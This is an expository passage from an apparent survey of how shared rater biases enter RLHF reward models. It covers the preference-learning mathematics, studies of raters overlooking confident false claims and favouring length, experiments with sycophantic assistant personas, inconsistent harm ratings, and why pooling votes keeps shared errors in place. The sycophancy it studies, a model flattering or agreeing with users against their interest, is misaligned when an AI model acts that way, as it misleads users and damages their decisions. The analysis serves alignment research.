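# Systematic Rater Error in Reward Models Trained on Aggregated Human Preferences

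## How human judgements become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for good behaviour but can find people who recognise it. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each response a single score. The developers then train the original model to produce responses that score highly. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all trained with some version of this process, though their developers also use signals other than human votes.

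The people who judge are called raters, and each recorded choice is a vote. Some of the raters' mistakes are random, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, and these average to zero over many raters and occasions. Others are systematic, which means they recur in the same direction on a recognisable kind of case, as when a rater keeps favouring the longer of two answers. The shared error is whatever remains of a systematic error after averaging it over all raters. It matters because the usual defence against human error, asking more humans, does not remove it, and because some critics of the method, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, base their case on errors that raters make predictably.

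### From a prompt to a policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network fitted to those choices supplied the reward. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that had no ready-made reward function.

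*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a broad range of written requests. The model from the 2022 paper, InstructGPT, is still the clearest worked example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on those answers gave the starting policy (the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt). The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all made by one person in one sitting.

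Because of cost, most comparisons in that dataset were judged by only one contractor each, so the "pooled" votes are mostly single opinions about different pairs, which the reward model has to combine. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces with five- or eight-point scales on which a rater marks how much better one response is than another. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. Lambert also points out that the preferred response need not be correct, since the rater only chose it over the alternative and both may be wrong.

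To get from votes to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. The difference in scores is the log-odds of the preference, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that A is preferred divided by the chance that B is. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a vote add together in this kind of model.

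The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number. Developers fit it by making the recorded votes as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

Loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that won, y_l the response that lost, and E an average over the dataset. Suppose that many raters voted on one pair and a share p of them chose A. Write d for r(A) − r(B). The average loss on that pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), and its slope in d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. A reward model flexible enough to fit the pair perfectly therefore reproduces the vote share. The loss contains no term for whether the winner deserved to win.

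The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the answers their contractors wrote had an average score of zero.

Next comes the optimisation. Writing π for the policy in training and π₀ for the starting policy, the developers look for the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

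The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely gives. The coefficient β controls how strongly this drift is penalised. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training data, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

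In practice developers approach the maximum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called PPO, but the exact solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and since a divergence is never negative, the best choice is π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this a statistical reading, in which the starting policy is the prior belief, the reward supplies the evidence and π* is the updated belief. For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) drops out:

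π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

So training multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends on the reward difference and β. A one-point difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run the solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, since it sums over every possible response, but the Bradley-Terry formula needs only a difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the two copies of Z(x) cancel. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

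Loss(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the votes, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. DPO keeps the same assumption about votes, so it does not by itself remove rater error. Rafailov and colleagues show that each DPO step puts more weight on pairs where the implicit reward is "wrong", meaning contrary to the recorded vote.

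### Error by which standard

A vote can be mistaken only relative to some standard, and there are at least four candidates: the facts, the rater's instructions, the judgement the rater would reach on reflection, and the good of the person who uses the answer. These overlap with a familiar list in the philosophy of alignment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), for instance, separates doing what a person instructs from doing what the person intends, and adds that a clearly expressed intention may itself be faulty.

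InstructGPT shows how rating instructions can conflict with the facts. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and discussed the cannonball's size and density, even though the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own guidance was partly to blame. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have led raters to reward hedging and the reward model to learn that preference. If they are right, raters who followed their instructions taught the model to evade a plain question.

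Whether a vote is correct can also depend on the rater's instructions. When InstructGPT's contractors produced training votes, they were told to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. The instructions for the final evaluations reversed that priority because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the team really cared about. The same vote for a useful answer containing a false claim could therefore be right in training and wrong in the final evaluations.

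The rater's judgement on reflection is an incomplete test because people sometimes have no settled preference to reflect on, though it seems fairer in holding them only to what they themselves would stand by. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings. One person had given 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to a reply that only returned a "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other. The greeting probably engaged no preference at all. The second case is harder to judge because both scores could have a sensible reason behind them, and the rater might endorse either on reflection. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such repeats, and classed 25 as the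 absence of any real attitude and 14 as preferences that the rater formed on the spot. They had picked those 44 for their inconsistency, so the proportions are weak evidence about votes in general, and they accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response mostly rest on stable preferences.

The person who uses the answer is almost never the rater. InstructGPT's contractors had to guess from the text of a prompt what its writer wanted, and they could not see what became of the answer. Even users' own choices are an uncertain guide to what is good for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people come to want what they are used to). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences as evidence of a person's values, norms and reasons, never as the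 target itself. On that view, a vote can be an error even if the rater would defend it after careful thought. If preferences are the target, a vote is an error only when it misreports the preference.

The choice of standard also determines whether anyone will notice the error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose votes trained it. A good result shows that the model fits those people's judgements, but not whether the judgements track anything that matters.

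### The parts of a vote

Once a standard is fixed, call a response's standing on it its quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give a compact way to write down everything else that goes into a vote. Pick an attribute, some feature of a response that may sway raters apart from quality: length, say, or a confident tone. Let a(A) be 1 if response A has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The log-odds with which rater k chooses A over B are then

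q(A) − q(B) + (t + d_k) · (a(A) − a(B))

Here q is quality, t is the shared tilt, and d_k is the difference between rater k's tilt and t. The deviations d_k average to zero over raters because t is defined as the average tilt. When both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the second half of the formula is zero and only quality counts.

The fourth part is random noise, which turns the log-odds into a choice. The model adds to the expression above a random number drawn from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, and the rater votes for A if the total is positive. The probability of a vote for A is then exactly σ of the expression. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula therefore already includes noise, but it has no terms for t or d_k, so fitting it to votes in the usual way assumes that both are zero.

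Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers entirely at random, because people can still make mistakes when one clip is far better. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring clip therefore never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in score. But a random answer is as likely to favour one clip as the other, so the correction accounts for random error but not systematic bias.

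Real votes may not separate this cleanly. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters who treated similar prompts consistently with raters who did not. The inconsistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency in any one of these raters would look like noise, but as a group they tend to be more permissive. Adding attributes to the formula is algebraically simple, since each adds a term of the same form, but the formula can represent this tendency only if someone has identified the right attribute and included it.

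Suppose, here and in the rest of the argument, that a user asks a question with a definite answer. Response A is correct and hedged, while response B is wrong and confident. The standard is factual correctness, by which A is better by 0.5 log-odds, so raters with no tilt would choose it 62% of the time. The figure is this low because many of them cannot easily check the answer. But the raters share a tilt of 1.0 towards confidence, which only B has. For a rater with no individual deviation, the sum is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so that rater chooses the correct answer 38% of the time.

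The tilt will vary between raters. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.8, the spread that Ferrara and colleagues gave to simulated raters of the same class. A rater one standard deviation below the average then has a tilt of 0.2 and picks the correct answer 57% of the time, while a rater one standard deviation above has a tilt of 1.8 and picks it 21% of the time.

A tilt of 1.0 is large but plausible. In MultiPref, a dataset with about 31,000 votes by 227 raters, Ferrara and colleagues found that clearly longer answers beat shorter ones by 0.99 log-odds, and that answers with Markdown formatting won by 0.98. These raw figures include any real advantage that longer answers have. When the same team estimated the tilt towards length while training a policy, they got between 0.69 and 0.81. The example assumes the direction of the tilt. Raters given InstructGPT's guidance may well have leaned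 the other way, towards the hedged answer.

A vote for B is an error judged by the facts, but it may not be one under the instructions if they put helpfulness first and B reads as the more usable reply. The rater might withdraw the vote after seeing the answer checked, or might insist that a straight answer is worth the risk. A user who acts on B will usually be worse off. The dataset records only that B won. Four parts lie behind that record: the quality, the shared tilt, the individual deviation and the noise. Which of them reach the trained model, and how large are they by then?

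## Which errors human raters have in common

Votes alone do not show how much of a preference comes from the quality of a response and how much from a bias that raters share. To establish a shared error, a researcher has to show that many raters have the same preference and that it is wrong by a standard independent of the votes. Factual accuracy is the easiest standard to apply, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that checked the claims raters had judged. For length, flattery and harm, researchers can measure a shared preference more easily than they can agree on whether it is a mistake.

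### False claims that raters let through

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They instructed the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, and did not show raters this instruction. One group of crowdworkers scored each output for quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors such as false claims, and a third rated how assertive the outputs sounded. Together, the three groups gave 7,200 annotations on 1,500 outputs. Because tone might also affect how many mistakes a model actually makes, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

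The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs had fewer errors probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false.

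This is an error both by the facts and by the raters' instructions, which told them to assess factual accuracy in absolute terms. Most raters would presumably change their mark if they saw the false claim. The weak point is the answer key, which Hosking and colleagues wrote while testing their own hypothesis, and they accept that it is not strictly unbiased. The models they used also date from 2023. Newer models make fewer and subtler mistakes, so the effect could now be smaller or larger.

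The quality scores are harder to interpret. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may simply sound more assured. The quality raters were also free to use whatever criteria they thought important, so preferring a firm tone did not violate their instructions. These results support the direction of the tilt in the running example, where raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. We can't estimate the tilt's size from them, because Hosking and colleagues measured how often raters reported errors, while a tilt of 1.0 describes how often a response wins.

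An earlier round of the same study, with 900 outputs, suggests why factual errors get past raters. Refusing to answer lowered a response's overall score more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes sense because checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. When raters saw responses that a model had written for other prompts, they rightly marked them as irrelevant, but they also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the prompt. So even when raters are asked about accuracy separately, their general impression of a response can influence their answer.

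Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found a related leniency in human labels for summaries. The benchmarks they studied count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but raters usually gave one label for the whole text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether those labels follow the strict rule or behave more like the share of supported sentences. They had no human labels for individual sentences, so they had five language models judge each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They then compared the human label with the minimum of these judgements, which is 0 if any sentence fails, and with the mean.

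HaluEval is the largest of the four benchmarks, with 20,000 summaries. When the most accurate of the five models was the judge, the human label on HaluEval correlated at 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. The correlation with the mean was the stronger one for all five judges on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks.

Inaccurate judges could produce this pattern on their own, because one false alarm from a judge lowers the minimum to zero but lowers the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge could err before the comparison became unreliable, and a manual check of 492 sentences put all five judges within that limit. They also examined summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which every judge flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 14% of the human-approved summaries on three benchmarks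 and 40% on AggreFact-Other. A reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that the source did not support 61 of them.

These labels are too lenient, but the cause may be that raters overlook false sentences rather than average across sentences. A rater who means to apply the strict rule but sometimes overlooks a false sentence is more likely to reject a summary with three false sentences than a summary with one, so the labels will track the mean anyway. Suppose each summary has three sentences, each sentence is false 30% of the time, and the rater overlooks half of the false ones. The labels then correlate at 0.59 with the mean and 0.57 with the minimum. If the rater overlooks 70% of them, the correlations are 0.46 and 0.41, a gap about as large as many that Zhang and colleagues observed.

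Whether it is an error to label a summary with one false sentence "faithful" depends on why the rater did so. A rater who missed the sentence is wrong about the facts, but one who noticed it may be using "faithful" in its ordinary sense, and is wrong only by the benchmark's rule. The mistake hardly matters to the user if it is a wrong adjective in a product summary, but it does matter if it is a wrong dose in a medical one.

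### Length, and the line between error and taste

Longer answers in MultiPref had a lead of 0.99 log-odds, which amounts to a win rate of about 73%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that raters have "a baseline preference or bias for longer responses" even at equal quality. That wording leaves open whether raters value length or favor it by mistake.

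Collecting more votes cannot show how much of the raters' shared preference for longer answers is error. Without the individual deviations, the log-odds of a vote for A are q(A) − q(B) + t · (a(A) − a(B)), where q is quality, t is the tilt, and a now marks the longer answer. If length deserves credit worth c log-odds, adding c · a to the quality of every response and subtracting c from the tilt leaves the total unchanged. Two researchers therefore predict the same votes, for any number of raters, even if one thinks length is worth nothing and the other thinks it is worth the full 0.99.

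Raters' preference for long, formatted answers could be a matter of taste, since longer answers often explain more, headings and lists help people find things, and a person is the best authority on what they like to read. It could also be an error, since raters look for shortcuts. Hosking and colleagues note that annotators tend to judge by surface properties when checking is laborious, and length is an easy stand-in for thoroughness.

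Whether a preference for long answers is an error depends largely on why the rater has it. A rater who prefers them because they seem more thorough may be wrong about the answer, while one who simply likes length is not mistaken about anything. An experimenter could separate the two by padding an answer with words that add no claims and telling some of the raters about the padding. If the preference disappears among the raters who were told, it was a mistaken inference, and if it persists, it is a taste. But raters are paid to read the answer and have no further use for it, whereas a user in a hurry may want a shorter one. The same vote could therefore match the rater's considered judgement and be wrong for the user.

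### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when independent judgement would serve them better. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that in existing preference data, responses that agreed with the user could be preferred even when they were no more truthful. Later studies had people interact with flattering assistants and asked what they thought of them.

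*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two such studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, with confidence intervals well above zero. They also trusted the sycophantic model's reliability and integrity more. According to Naveed and Fain's summary of this work, people who consulted such a model about a personal conflict became more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

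Enjoying agreement is a matter of taste, but trusting a source more because it agrees looks like an error, since agreement is poor evidence of reliability. The damage to the relationship harms the user regardless of what they think of the response.

Naveed and Fain's own experiments complicate the view that people simply reward praise. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. An "objective" persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no such instructions. They first gave the personas a test of common misconceptions in which a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. The objective persona's accuracy was 81.9%, the baseline's 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona's 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions with a randomly assigned persona, and 198 others used one for feedback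 on their emails.

Participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Yet neither sycophantic persona scored significantly above the baseline. Participants seem to have disliked contradiction more than they enjoyed extra praise. But on one benchmark, the baseline already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. The baseline may have been agreeable enough that more agreement did not improve its ratings.

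Those ratings are not clearly errors. The policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, have no established correct answers, and participants had little chance to see which persona kept to correct answers under pressure. They may have been right that the objective persona was less respectful. In the writing task, final quality did not differ significantly between personas, so approval of a more agreeable assistant had no visible downside, at least there.

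People also stop rewarding flattery when it becomes too obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated responses to conflicts at work and in private life, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Ratings generally improved from critical to neutral or affirming responses, then fell for the two most flattering levels, though the fall seemed milder in some private conflicts. A model of votes that treats agreement as either present or absent cannot represent this rise and fall. Extrapolating from raters' preference for affirming over critical responses would also wrongly predict that they prefer fawning responses to affirming ones.

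Participants in the live studies were also users, discussing their own opinions or emails, whereas a paid rater usually reads a stranger's prompt and has no pride invested in it. Egocentric bias, a mechanism suggested in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, applies to both groups. It leads raters to endorse responses that match their own beliefs. This produces a shared error only where raters share the belief, as with a misconception that nearly all of them hold. If half of them favour a policy and half oppose it, the bias appears in their individual deviations instead.

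### What raters believe about the model

A rater's vote can also depend on how capable they think the model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly but much worse if it sometimes drifts. A rater comparing videos of a safe journey on each road has to guess how the trained car will drive.

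One experiment tested whether such guesses change votes. Before voting, one group watched a simulated car drive safely, a second watched it swerve across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious way to drive the same route legally. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, meaning that a randomly chosen person from the crash group favoured caution more than a randomly chosen person from the safe-drive group 31 percentage points more often than the reverse.

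The result from Dandekar and colleagues calls for caution. They excluded 113 of their 259 recruits for reasons such as failing attention checks, randomly dropped a few more to leave 46 in each group, and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, so it is unclear whether the crash made people more careful, the safe drive made them bolder, or both. The study also concerns driving rather than text. A comparable case for text might be a rater who doubts that a model can give medical advice and therefore prefers the response that sends the user to a doctor, even when the other response is correct.

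Dandekar and colleagues propose a standard for such votes. Raters should hold whatever beliefs lead to the best trained agent, given the comparisons on offer, and these need not include the belief that a limited agent will act perfectly. In a simulated grid with two dangerous squares, they varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater assumed it would. When the agent moved at random half the time, votes from a rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed a perfect agent. With 10% random moves, however, the rater who wrongly assumed perfection did better (3.11 against 1.47). We therefore can't tell whether the participants who saw the crash voted better or worse than the others by this standard without knowing how the trained car would drive.

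Unlike the driving study, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) has correct answers against which to measure its participants' errors. Participants corrected labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. The system's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people treated the next seven, which suggests that a brief impression of a system's accuracy does not always last. General attitudes to AI mattered more. People with a favourable view of AI left more of the system's mistakes uncorrected, while people with a less favourable view changed more labels, sometimes needlessly, and were more accurate overall. Leaving a wrong label in place is a factual error, and a company's raters could easily share it if most of them like AI.

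### Raters who contradict themselves

Most of these studies assume that a rater's vote expresses a settled judgement, good or bad. Ghafouri and colleagues question this and divide annotation responses into four kinds. Two are kinds they found among PRISM's repeated ratings: non-attitudes, where the rater has no opinion, and constructed preferences, which the rater forms on the spot. The third kind, measurement artefacts, reflects the task, for instance when a rater misunderstands the scale. The fourth is genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across rewordings, and to fit the person's other attitudes and choices.

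Checking raters for consistency can expose much of this, but it can miss differences in how raters interpret the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet they can both be perfectly consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. That figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same response both times. In the others, the rater may sensibly have given different scores to different answers. The researchers classified the 44 pairs in which both the response and the model were the same. Of these, 39 were non-attitudes or constructed preferences, four were artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a response that merely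 repeated the prompt, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers considered the type of content when classifying, which partly explains that pattern.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, which has 100 raters, to test whether wording affects scores. They chose three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

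| Subject of the paired prompts | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

About the same share of raters contradicted themselves on the security prompts as on the reactor prompts. On the security prompts, raters shifted in both directions between the two wordings, and the means were almost equal. On the reactor prompts, the second wording lowered the mean by 15 points, so the rewording shifted ratings in one direction overall. Only the reactor result looks like a shared error, and only if the two requests are equally harmful. A single researcher judged that they were, but the first wording includes the phrase "ignoring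 alarms", which may make that request more harmful.

In a third analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently each rater scored prompts within a theme of harm, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance they would expect from randomly chosen prompts scored by the same person, and called the result the inconsistency ratio. A low ratio means that the rater scores prompts on a theme much alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. When raters were split into a more consistent and a less consistent half by this ratio, the mean harm scores of the two halves differed by 13.19 points. Across all raters, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the mean harm score.

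Ghafouri and colleagues write in their abstract that filtering out high-inconsistency raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The second figure is misleading, because 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, some 6.6 points if both halves scored equally many prompts. To count flips, they simulated majority votes with panels of five raters drawn from each half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some prompts would probably flip under almost any selection of raters, because the majority in a small panel can easily change when raters are almost evenly split.

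Still, because the less consistent raters lean towards permissiveness, the decision to keep or drop them changes what the dataset records as harmful.

This does not show which labels were right, because Ghafouri and colleagues define the ratio from the raters' scores alone, with no outside judgement of how harmful a prompt is. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions weapons will have a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a question about a weapon's history from a request to build one, although a good rater should make that distinction. The stricter half may have been more careful, or may just have made fewer distinctions. Harm ratings are also partly forecasts of what would happen if a model answered, and nobody checked whether they were accurate.

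Ghafouri and colleagues treat low ratios as a sign of valid preferences, but they say it is still unknown whether filtering by ratio would improve a reward model. They also found no easy way to identify inconsistent raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation.

### Working conditions as a possible cause

Working conditions might also shift raters' preferences in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people who work for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions start to prefer different responses, perhaps ones that offer quick and intense emotional validation. They set out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but present no measurements of raters.

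In their model, a response's score depends partly on the rater's state s, so a rater in that state prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)). The dataset reflects the average of these probabilities over all the states in which people voted. If the states vary evenly around a normal one, their effects behave much like random noise. But if most raters are under strain most of the time, the average shifts, even if raters' states are independent of one another. Shared conditions could make matters worse by causing raters' judgments to shift in the same direction. A developer who checks quality by measuring rater agreement would then find high agreement and see no reason to worry.

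Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers might carry the strain over from labelling harmful content to ranking responses, or that the ranking task might itself expose them to upsetting material. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference ranking. A direct test would need records of each rater's workload, breaks and earlier assignments, which the available datasets usually lack.

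Even if the effect turns out to be real, whether it counts as an error depends on the standard. A rater who would vote differently after a night's sleep has probably made a mistake by their own considered judgement. But some users are also exhausted or distressed, and a rater in the same condition may better predict what they want to read, though not necessarily what would help them.

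## What pooling many raters removes and what it leaves

Pooling votes cancels their random noise and most of the effect of individual deviations, but it does not reduce the tilt that raters share. In the running example, a rater with no tilt picks A, the correct but hedged answer, with probability 0.62. If 101 such raters vote independently, the majority picks A about 99.4% of the time. If they all share a tilt of 1.0 towards confidence, each rater's probability of picking A falls to 0.38, the majority picks A about 0.6% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

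The binomial distribution gives these figures. Without the tilt, the number of correct votes among 101 averages 63 with a standard deviation of about 5, so a count below 51 is rare. With the tilt, the average is 38, and a count above 50 is just as rare.

This gives every rater the same tilt. If the tilts instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, as before, a randomly chosen rater picks A 39% of the time and the majority of 101 is right about 1% of the time. Roughly a quarter of these raters have a tilt below 0.5 and so choose correctly more often than not, but the others outvote them.

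Reward models fit the share of votes rather than the majority's verdict, but pooling affects both in the same way. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the average of m raters' votes is an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with a variance that falls as 1/m. In the running example, the estimate of the 39% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten votes and 1.5 with 1,000. As votes are added, the estimate approaches how often people choose A, which is not the same as how good A is.

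### When larger juries do better

People usually cite a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 in favour of large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for it. Voters must be correct or incorrect independently of one another, and each must have the same probability p of being correct, with p greater than one half. The chance of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and converges to 1. The convergence follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches p.

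By the same argument, when p is below one half, the share of correct votes settles below one half as the pool grows, so the majority in a large pool is almost certainly wrong. The tilted raters in the running example vote independently but fail the competence condition.

Pooling more raters can leave errors in place even when raters are right more often than not across all pairs. Suppose that in 70% of pairs the two responses have the same tone, so that the tilt cancels and each vote is right 62% of the time, and that the other 30% are like the running example. A vote on a randomly chosen pair is then right 55% of the time. If all votes were independent, Condorcet's theorem would apply, and a majority of 101 raters would be right 84% of the time, approaching 100% as more raters were added. Instead, the majority is right on nearly all the pairs with matching tones and wrong on nearly all the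 others, so its accuracy stays at about 70% however many raters are added.

The raters' votes are not independent here, even though the raters never speak to one another. If one rater gets a pair wrong, that pair is more likely to be misleading, so other raters are more likely to get it wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence. Votes on any single pair are independent, but there are some pairs on which the raters are not competent. The raters are competent on average across all pairs, but then their votes are not independent.

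A newer theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann relaxes the competence condition. Voters may do worse than chance in some circumstances, as long as they are correct with probability 0.6 at least as often as with probability 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities equally far above and below 0.5. Larger groups still do better under this condition, but only up to a ceiling, which is the probability that circumstances make voters more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that circumstances make the two equally likely. For the mixture of pairs above, the ceiling is 70%.

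Misleading text can also limit the accuracy of pooled judgments, even when the raters have no systematic bias. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who all see the same testimony and exhibits. Sometimes that evidence would mislead even an ideal observer, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, but it doesn't change the evidence, so the majority's reliability converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

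Raters who judge a response from its text alone are in a similar position. Suppose an ideal reader would pick the better response from the text 80% of the time, and each rater agrees with the ideal reader 70% of the time. A single rater is then right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), the same as an untilted rater in the running example. But a very large panel of these raters is right 80% of the time rather than 100%.

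Whether the running example fits this model depends on how an ideal reader would treat the confident tone. If confident answers are usually better informed, an ideal reader with no way to check might also choose B, and the evidence would have misled the raters. If an ideal reader would discount the tone, the raters share a misreading of the evidence. Dietrich and List exclude this second case by assuming that each juror is more likely than not to agree with the ideal observer, whatever the evidence. Their ceiling of 80% is therefore optimistic for raters who share a habit of misreading.

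### Random flips

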